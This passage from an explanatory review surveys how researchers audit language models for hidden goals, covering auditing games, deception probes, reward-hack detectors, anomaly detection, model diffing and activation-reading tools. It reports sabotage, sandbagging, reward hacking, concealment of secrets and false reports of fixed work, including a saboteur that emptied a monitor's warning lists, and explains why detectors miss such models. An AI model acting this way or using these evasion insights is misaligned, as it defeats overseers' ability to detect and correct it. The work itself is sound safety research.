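Auditors can also use a wider range of seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, for a total of 181, with scenarios such as several AI systems colluding or a model holding private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Its developers recommend brainstorming widely, including about behaviours that don't yet seem plausible. This should help, just as a longer list of motives helps a counterintelligence agency, but somebody still has to think of each scenario, and I expect most brainstorming sessions to miss very unusual goals.

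### Letting the model raise the subject

The three best tools in the table avoid this problem by getting the model to supply the ideas. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. Another tool has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the auditor chose. In the successful versions, a second AI writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

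One planted behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, shows why this works. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary conversation, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it often wrote as somebody from Anthropic, because its training examples featured such people. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different AI companies. On the models with weaker training against confession, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

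The automatic variety mattered as much as the technique, because without it these tools did no better than ordinary conversation. The agent did not use plain text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled answers with words the model would probably have produced anyway.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. A goal that arises by accident comes without documents describing it, so the second group is probably the better guide to detecting such goals.

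### Averages that hid two saboteurs

Looking for sabotage makes more sense when a model has been trained to commit it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. To generate the training examples, they told a model that Anthropic had behaved dangerously and unethically, and that the model should therefore harm the company. This motive is ideological, much like that of some human spies. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to evade an audit.

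Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, and reported that the problem was fixed.

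The automated results alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that had learned to do as much damage as possible. The other two had average scores no higher than the benign models, even on the measure that targeted their misbehaviour directly, "unprompted sabotage of Anthropic".

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose a benign model's transcripts have an average sabotage score of 0.20. A saboteur behaves identically except in 1% of its transcripts, which score 0.90. Its average is 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.207. A second benign model that is slightly more erratic might average 0.23 and look worse than the saboteur. But if an auditor sorts the saboteur's 2,100 transcripts by score, the 21 bad ones should be near the top.

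The human auditor read the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour, and many of the incriminating ones also ranked high for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", a score that assumes very little about a model's goals. The sabotage scores also helped him, since the judge almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues did not test how he would have done with only one kind of score, so we can't tell from the game which was more useful.

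The choice of baseline also mattered. The two benign models in the game misbehaved erratically, and much more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. Compared with that version, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores, but so would both benign models.

Reading the worst transcripts works for catching rare, blatant acts. It would help much less against a model that does every task slightly badly, because each transcript would look like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to measure average performance in that case.

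### Harmless oddities and a good imitation

An earlier game was about that quieter kind of misbehaviour, *sandbagging*, which means hiding one's true abilities. Sandbagging could lead developers to underestimate how dangerous a model is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors knew what behaviour to look for but had no motive to guide their search. They could also compare each model with a weaker one they knew was benign.

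The team that built the models gave some of them harmless quirks to cause false alarms. The table shows the auditors' estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging, before and after they were allowed to train the models themselves.

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
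| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours and judged only Oak correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. In the second phase, they judged Cedar and Maple correctly but reversed their correct judgement of Oak, so they finished with two of the five models right.

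Both main weaknesses of anomaly detection appear in these results. The benign models looked suspicious because they were odd, which has little to do with dishonesty. The baseline for Yew was also misleading, because Yew appeared to be a large model but performed like a small one. Cedar, by contrast, was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to match the weaker model's probabilities for each next word, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a less able system. In terms of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this training pushed the likelihood ratio for its ordinary answers close to one.

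The auditors exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer to a test question, which made its performance jump. A model that lacks a skill shouldn't usually acquire it from one example, so this method works a little like a consistency check. But some benign models improved too, which made the method better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Oak shows how hard it can be to choose the right consistency check. It underperformed when its tool description was indented by four spaces, the usual format, and performed best when the indent was two spaces. Indentation should not affect an agent's ability, so a check that varied it would have exposed Oak immediately. The auditors could change the model's inputs freely, but there are endless harmless changes to try, and nothing about sandbagging suggests trying indentation.

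### Training models to confess

A newer approach is to have the model report its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one small add-on that makes each of these models describe its own behaviour. They hope the add-on will also work on models whose behaviour nobody knows.

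The add-on worked fairly well on AuditBench, where an agent using it succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool in the same comparison reached 53%, but the AuditBench paper gives 58% for text completion, so the real advantage may be small.

On the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 biases, while the model on its own revealed two. But the model never reported trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have had a list of biases and still needed to work out the goal behind them.

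The add-on also has a high false positive rate. A model with none of the behaviours from the add-on's training still tends to claim some of them. On the two sandbagging models, 33% of answers mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 16% on similar models that weren't sandbagging. One such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, which is helpful but far from proof.

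This detector assumes no single motive, but it learned from a list of behaviours that people wrote, and the list still affects what it finds. Training on more varied behaviours helped, as it did with the photographs of cats and ships. In tests with a smaller model, increasing the categories of behaviour from one to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions from about 21% to 64% on new examples of the same general kinds of behaviour as in training. On AuditBench, which was less like the training data, the rate rose from 2% to 10% with five categories and did not improve with more.

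### Sabotage by a human expert

In the most recent game, described in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a false conclusion without getting caught. This produced ten honest and twelve sabotaged records. The 25 human auditors received one record at a time and had 90 minutes to examine it, with help from AI systems and permission to run experiments.

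The auditors had an AUC of 0.59, which isn't reliably better than chance. The best AI models scored 0.73 and 0.74 without running any experiments. At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of sabotage by about 1.6. If one project in a hundred involved sabotage, more than 98% of flags would be false alarms.

These auditors' instructions described acts, such as adding bugs, leaving out inconvenient results or answering a slightly different question, and nobody had misled them about the saboteur's motive. Detection was still hard, probably because honest research also contains bugs and poor choices. Not assuming a motive removes one source of error, but it doesn't make a skilled saboteur's work look different from an ordinary researcher's.

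Finding one flaw didn't lead the auditors to the others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two major ones. Different auditors did notice different things. A single audit earned 22% of the available credit for identifying sabotage, while all the audits of each record together earned 47%, assuming someone could pick out the correct diagnoses. Pooling had also helped Anthropic's AI agents, and a varied group of detectors did well in PRODIGAL.

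### Planted goals

People chose every goal in these games, so even the strange ones had to occur to someone, and putting chocolate in soup is strange in a way that people find amusing. Training might produce goals that nobody would think of or have a word for. The auditors also usually come from the same small field as the people who plant the goals, so they may guess a planted goal more easily than one that arose by accident.

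Planted goals are also narrow. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that models trained on one narrow behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect, because the training leaves clear marks inside them. The sandbagging models, however, were trained directly to deceive, which may have made them harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

Success in an auditing game therefore doesn't guarantee success with a real model. In its assessment of a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It then added tests that directly target those behaviours.

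None of the games isolates the effect of assuming a motive. The AuditBench comparison comes closest, but Petri's transcripts gave the agent longer conversations and more to read, as well as a bias towards sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues note in their summary that the seeds don't match the planted behaviours closely. An equally long set of transcripts from everyday tasks might also have distracted the agent, but nobody tested this.

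### A game that could settle the question

A decisive game would keep everything the same except what the auditors assume. It could work like this:

1. One team designs a motive-based audit around a written list of goals, such as gaining power, surviving and earning reward. Another team designs a motive-agnostic audit that uses everyday tasks, a baseline of normal behaviour and consistency checks. Both finish before anyone trains the models.
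2. A separate team, which hasn't seen either audit, trains the bad models. Half of them get a goal from the list. The others get a goal that isn't on it, drawn at random from a large pool.
3. The same team trains benign models with harmless oddities, like those in the sandbagging game. Otherwise, auditors could win just by noticing that somebody had tampered with a model.
4. Copies of the same AI auditor carry out both audits, with the same tools and the same number of transcripts, and give every model a suspicion score.
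5. The organisers set each audit's threshold so that both flag the same share of benign models, and then compare recall.

The models with listed goals and those with unlisted goals should commit the same harmful acts. For example, two models might both falsify software test results, one to earn wider access to the company's servers and the other to make the number of passed tests even. If the second model did something milder, auditors might miss it because the act was milder, not because of the model's goal.

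Suppose the game gave these invented results at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Audit | Recall on listed goals | Recall on unlisted goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motive-based | 80% | 30% |
| Motive-agnostic | 55% | 45% |

The motive-based audit loses 50 percentage points when the goal isn't on the list. Part of that loss may have nothing to do with the assumption, because unlisted goals could simply be harder for anyone to detect. The motive-agnostic audit provides an estimate of this, since it never used the list and still loses 10 points. The cost of the assumption is the difference between the two losses:

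$$D=(r_{M,L}-r_{M,U})-(r_{A,L}-r_{A,U})$$

$r$ is recall, $M$ and $A$ stand for the motive-based and motive-agnostic audits, and $L$ and $U$ stand for listed and unlisted goals. In the example, $D$ is 50 − 10 = 40 points. The motive-based audit would still catch more bad models overall than the motive-agnostic audit if more than 37.5% of the bad models had listed goals.

The game would need a lot of models. With 20 benign ones, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 5%. Measuring a rate of 1% with any confidence would take at least several hundred. This is expensive but possible, since Shenoy and colleagues trained more than 600 models for their introspection adapters. The organisers should also plant goals in several ways, because the AuditBench results varied so much with the training method.

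The organisers could produce some of the bad models through flawed training instead of planting goals in them. They might reward a model for passing tests that contain errors, let it develop whatever motives result, and record only the harm it does. They couldn't be sure which column of the table such a model belonged in, but they could check whether the audit that did better on planted goals also did better on these models. Even then, the game would measure only how recall varies with the goal. To use the recall formula, they would also need the share of real models with each goal, which they would have to estimate by observing models that nobody had tampered with.

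## Detectors that read a model's activations and outputs

The audits in these games took hours or days, so a company that runs a model in millions of sessions can't audit each one that way. It needs detectors that score sessions automatically or compare each new version of a model with the last. These detectors can use the model's activations as well as its outputs. Each layer produces thousands of activations for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, and these may contain information that the finished text doesn't.

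### Training a probe to recognise lies

A *linear probe* is about the simplest detector that researchers can build from activations. They can train one to detect deception as follows:

1. Have the model answer the same factual questions twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie.
2. Record the activations at one layer during each answer, and label them honest or deceptive.
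3. Find the weights that best separate the two groups.
4. Run the probe on ordinary conversations and set a threshold that flags, say, 1% of them.

The probe's score is a weighted sum:

$$s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_nh_n$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights. If an activation tends to be higher when the model lies, it usually gets a positive weight.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every lie in those examples came from a prompt telling the model to play a criminal, the probe might learn to detect criminal characters and could miss a polite lie about a failed software test. The detector that learned to look for blue digits had the same weakness.

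A deception probe is a targeted detector, but it doesn't assume a final goal, because lying, like power, is useful for many goals. A good probe might catch a saboteur who falsely reports that a program is fixed. It might also catch the model that put chocolate in soup, if the model denied having a hidden goal. It would miss a model that openly deletes a hospital's backups.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built deception probes in 2025. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such detectors properly. The paper mainly concerns *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to accomplish something. To label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants, and often can't tell this from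 a transcript.

An animal can mislead others without any idea of what they believe. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. But a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Checking whether the dog gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical could help show whether it is responding to what the owner believes. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player, so a probe that catches it won't necessarily catch a model that deceives strategically.

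Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing that way. Rejected applicants are harmed equally either way, so a detector that flags only deliberate concealment could miss a serious harm. Smith and colleagues accept that other kinds of deception matter, but think developers can often find those with ordinary behavioural tests, which a strategic deceiver might try to subvert.

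Another difficulty is that many tests, including those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, put the model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may treat this as a request to play a part. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a false answer may be sincere.

Kretschmar and colleagues chose a broader target for Liars' Bench, a set of tests they created in 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, this approach counts a model as lying if it states something it believes to be false, whatever it hopes to achieve. Labelling a lie this way doesn't require knowing the model's motive, but it still requires knowing what the model believes, so Smith and colleagues expect the definition to help only partly. They also accept that a probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but nobody can measure what share of strategic lies it catches without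 a reliable set of them.

### Detectors of reward hacking

Reward hacking is often easier to label than deception, because researchers can check whether a model edited the tests it was supposed to pass. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes detectors trained on labelled examples of reward hacking. Part of its data comes from a setting where the model could edit the tests. This part has 74,700 attempts at 500 programming problems for training the detectors and 15,200 attempts at 190 other problems for testing them.

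The best detector had an AUC of 0.995 and caught 86% of the hacks at the stricter of two thresholds, set at 0.1%. Two others had almost identical AUCs of 0.973 and 0.974, but at that threshold one caught 67% of the hacks and the other 17%, so a company choosing between them by AUC would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

These detectors clearly work on new problems, though those problems may not involve new ways of cheating. No problem appears in both the training and test sets, but the same kind of shortcut can. As with ADBench, a high score could therefore overestimate recall on a shortcut that nobody labelled.

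Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether language models could recognise a much wider range of reward hacks without training on labelled examples. They listed 54 kinds of hack, from changing the tests to writing needlessly long comments that make code look better. An AI agent wrote coding conversations containing these hacks, and clean conversations designed to be hard to recognise as clean. After three software engineers reviewed them, 517 conversations remained, 249 of them clean.

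The judges were leading models from January 2026, so newer ones may do better. They read the conversations either one at a time or in groups of up to ten. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read them one at a time and 63% when it could compare them.

The score is an average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for clean ones. F1 combines recall, $r$, with precision, $p$, the share of flags that are correct:

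$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

On this collection, random guessing would score about 50%, and calling every conversation clean about 33%. A score of 45% is therefore very poor, and the judge probably gave most conversations the same verdict. Comparison helped a lot, but 63% is still far from reliable.

Judging conversations in groups brings a targeted detector closer to anomaly detection, because the clean conversations give the judge a baseline. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges did better when a group contained more clean conversations. This fits the earlier concern about misbehaviour that every copy of a model shares, which could leave the judge with too few clean conversations for comparison.

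The judges never saw the list of 54 kinds, but they knew they were looking for reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows that a baseline can help a detector with a known target, but not how the judges would have done if they had been asked only which conversation was odd.

### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without a target. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation.) He imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI system that predicts what the cameras will show. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The two pictures could be identical. His proposal has roughly four steps:

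1. Collect trusted cases, in which people are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras.
2. Find an explanation of why the system predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases.
3. In each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. Flag the case if it doesn't, even if the picture looks normal.

A designer doesn't have to imagine the thief or his motive. But the second step is extremely hard for a large model, and the main experiments so far use something cruder, a statistical description of the activations in trusted cases.

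The research group EleutherAI tested this on "quirky" language models. It trained them to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. The detector is first given only Alice's answers, then has to identify from the activations when the model is answering in Bob's way. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUC of 0.95.

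That test was too easy, because the detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted cases contained four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test cases contained the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. The extra names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse.

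One of their detectors measures how far a case's activations, $h$, are from those of the trusted cases:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, where $\mu$ is the average of the trusted activations and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single activation, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If trusted cases average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 8 has a distance of 3, but with a standard deviation of 10 its distance is only 0.3.

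Johnston and colleagues also tried a targeted probe and a consistency check. The probe was trained to separate correct statements from common misconceptions, which they thought might resemble Bob's mistakes. The consistency check repeated each question with an added statement that one answer was "no", and measured how much the model's answer shifted. The table gives AUCs for one of their two models, Mistral 7B.

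| Detector | What it learned from | All tasks | Addition | Hemisphere of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted cases | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted cases | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Misconception probe | Misconceptions and correct statements | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Rephrasing check | No training | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The *local outlier factor* compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

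The probe did about as well as the anomaly detectors on hemispheres, perhaps because a wrong answer about geography resembles an ordinary misconception. It did slightly worse than chance on addition. These results agree with PRODIGAL's and come from a rare direct comparison of targeted and untargeted detectors on the same misbehaviour. But the probe's target was only the researchers' best guess. A probe trained on labelled examples of Bob's answers would presumably have done much better on Bob, but might have been useless on a third character.

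The rephrasing check probably failed because Bob, like the loan officer who rejects everyone from one district, is consistent.

The most encouraging result is that the local outlier factor still had an AUC of 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. The activations therefore contained information about how the model reached its answer that the answer itself couldn't provide.

### Where the anomaly detectors failed

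The detectors did worse on the other model, Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that learned only from trusted cases averaged 0.76 at best, and scores on several tasks were close to chance. On some of these tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for questions about sentiment and city populations, and detection was poor there too.

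The population questions show how much a detector's results depend on the trusted cases. The researchers divided the questions by difficulty, which accidentally made the correct answer always "true" in one part of the data and never "true" among Alice's test cases. A detector given only one kind of normal answer can easily flag another kind as misbehaviour. But the detectors for Mistral averaged 0.91 on the same task, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

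Even an AUC of 0.85 wouldn't be enough for a company with millions of sessions. If the scores of normal and bad cases follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector with that AUC catches about 19% of bad cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 5% at 0.1%.

Detectors can improve if they are also given the unlabelled test cases, as in the method of Blanchard and colleagues. With these cases, the best average rose to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* similarly reports better results from scoring cases in batches than one at a time. It also reports that methods examining how activations affect the output didn't consistently beat methods using only the activations. The experiments therefore haven't yet shown much benefit from the "mechanistic" part of Christiano's proposal.

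An assumption about motive can re-enter when people choose the trusted cases. They have to decide that the model behaved well in those cases, and will usually check for the kinds of misbehaviour they know about. If a model flatters its users in every trusted case and nobody checks for flattery, the detector will learn that flattery is normal.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers can also use a model's earlier version as the baseline, which researchers call *model diffing*. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after additional training on the same 10,000 passages of text. They recorded the activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference:

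$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the passage, $j$ is the position of the token, and $N$ is the number of passages. The passages were unrelated to the additional training, but the difference still revealed what the training was about. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, a tool that translates activations into likely words turned the difference into "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

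The tests covered 33 models, including some trained on false facts about baking and one trained to love cats. An AI agent given clues from the method did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The agent's instructions gave no hint of the subject.

This success fits the earlier warning that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to detect. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training on too many examples of the same thing, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Somebody also has to interpret the traces, because the word "stocks" could come from a model whose goal is to ruin its users or from one whose developers wanted it to help accountants.

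Outsiders usually can't see a model's activations, but they can compare outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences into hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". The researchers then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They measured *frequency*, how often either model showed the behaviour, and *accuracy*, how often the model named in the hypothesis showed it more strongly when it appeared.

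For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts), so a short conversation could easily have missed the harmful advice. The comparison also showed that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, a change nobody had been looking for.

The method failed on a model from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) that had been trained to assume its user was a woman and to deny knowing this. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. The differences they found instead were shorter answers and factual errors, which were real side effects of the training. Prompts that invite assumptions about gender might have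 exposed the secret, but an auditor would first have to suspect that the model was making such an assumption.

Comparison can also produce too many differences. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. To separate important changes from trivial ones, Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, with examples for some of the scores. The search for differences assumes little about motive, but the ratings depend on what the raters treat as important. A rater focused on sabotage would probably give "adds chocolate to savoury recipes" a low score.

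*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also addresses false alarms, but those caused by chance differences. If a program tests 200 differences that don't exist and each has a 5% chance of passing, about ten will pass. The paper's method proposes differences using some prompts, tests them on others, and adjusts for the number of tests so that only about 5% of the differences it accepts should be flukes. An auditor can then be fairly confident that a difference is real, but still has to judge whether it is harmful.

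### Finding a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) combined model comparison with a *sparse autoencoder*. This program learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Theirs had 2.1 million features.

They studied a surprising effect of training on bad advice. After OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, a user who needed money quickly might receive suggestions to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The researchers looked for the cause as follows:

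1. They compared the average strength of each feature before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 that seemed most promising.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
3. They selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, including by checking that weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.
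4. They read the texts that activated these features most.

The most influential feature represented a "toxic persona". It was active in all the misaligned models examined, and it sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. The researchers propose using such features as an early-warning system.

The first step assumes fairly little about what the model wants, though the researchers measured the features on 44 prompts that they expected to reveal misalignment. The next two steps depend on the definition of a misaligned answer, which was one that showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Just expressing a desire for more power didn't count. A feature could therefore have changed a great deal and still not been selected if it only made the model behave in odd but harmless ways.

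The detector therefore targets models that take on a villainous character. It should work well on these models, which is valuable because many kinds of bad training produced them, but it may work less well on other kinds of misbehaviour. When a model learned to reward hack on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

### Asking questions about activations

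Features and word lists still need interpretation. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. Most required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. Others were questions about a model's instructions or yes-or-no questions about a text.

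None of this involved models with secrets, but the oracles still revealed some when the researchers tested them on the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained. When a model was hiding a word for the user to guess, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also beat the earlier activation methods at revealing the assumption about the user's gender, which the comparison of outputs had missed.

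Although the training was untargeted, the researchers knew what kind of secret each model had and asked about it directly. An auditor who didn't suspect an assumption about gender would have no reason to ask about one. Auditors can also ask broader questions. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) altered a model's activations to make it slightly more like a pirate, then asked an oracle questions such as whether the model was behaving strangely. The oracle detected the change before another language model could find any sign of it in the text.

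Most of the other results were discouraging. In one test, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. Another test compared problems that contained all the necessary information with problems that lacked some of it. The oracle received activations from identical words that the model had written for both kinds of problem, and its verdict was the same in 53 of 54 cases. It often seemed to reconstruct the nearby text and guess from that.

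The researchers also tested whether an oracle could detect *sycophancy*, in this case a model changing its answer to suit the user. The oracle had an AUC of 0.60, while a probe trained to detect sycophancy had 0.77. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers scored it on its training examples.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that part of the problem was that oracles tended to answer "no". On a different sycophancy task, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but using the probability it gave to "yes" as a score produced an AUC of 0.83. Better training data made their oracles less vague, but they call the gains in ability marginal and say the oracles still often make things up.

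Repeating a question can help an auditor tell which answers to trust. On the hidden-word models, one oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so an auditor would get no reliable answer to most questions.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without needing a question. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it consists of two language models. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

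$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ represents the original activations, $z$ the description, and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction. A description scores well if it contains the information the second model needs for the reconstruction, and nobody has to specify that information. The finished systems recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

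Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in their original languages. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. They also consider an unprompted description stronger evidence than an answer, because a question about Russian would have given the oracle a clue.

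The method also did well on a version of the auditing game about pleasing reward models. AI agents that could only talk to the model and read the descriptions were able to find the root cause of its behaviour. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The agents' success without seeing the training data partly answers the objection that agents win such games by finding incriminating documents in it, though the model had still learned its goal from such documents.

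One weakness is that the descriptions contain many false details, so the auditor's assumptions can again affect how they are interpreted. In one test, a tool gave Claude the wrong answer to a sum, 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, and an auditor looking for a deceptive model might have accepted that explanation. But the references appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, and another method suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and used that result. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

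The other weakness is that describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens. Auditors must choose which parts to read, and for large collections they need another model to search the descriptions for a chosen theme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to find out whether Claude recognised that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader look for descriptions that mentioned a test. The grader found such descriptions in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never said it suspected a test. But on an evaluation about blackmail, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because the random tokens missed the relevant passage. The descriptions may have covered thousands of subjects, but the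 grader reported only the one the researchers had told it to look for.

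## Observations from frontier models before and after release

Developers usually test a new model for signs of misalignment before releasing it and publish the results in a *system card*, a long document about what the model can do and how it behaves. These models may have goals that nobody planted, so the tests are closer to the real problem than auditing games are, although developers still have to decide what to look for.

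### What developers score

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. A judge model scores the sessions on roughly 30 traits. The table sorts some of the traits Anthropic looks for in this audit, in Petri and in its more specialised tests.

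| What the test looks for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A named motive | Self-preservation, favouritism towards Claude's own work, sycophancy |
| A forbidden act | Destroying data, deceiving users, sabotaging research, cheating on tests |
| General oddity | Bizarre behaviour that nothing in the conversation prompted |
| An ability, or an obstacle to testing | Keeping secrets, reasoning without writing it down, noticing a test |

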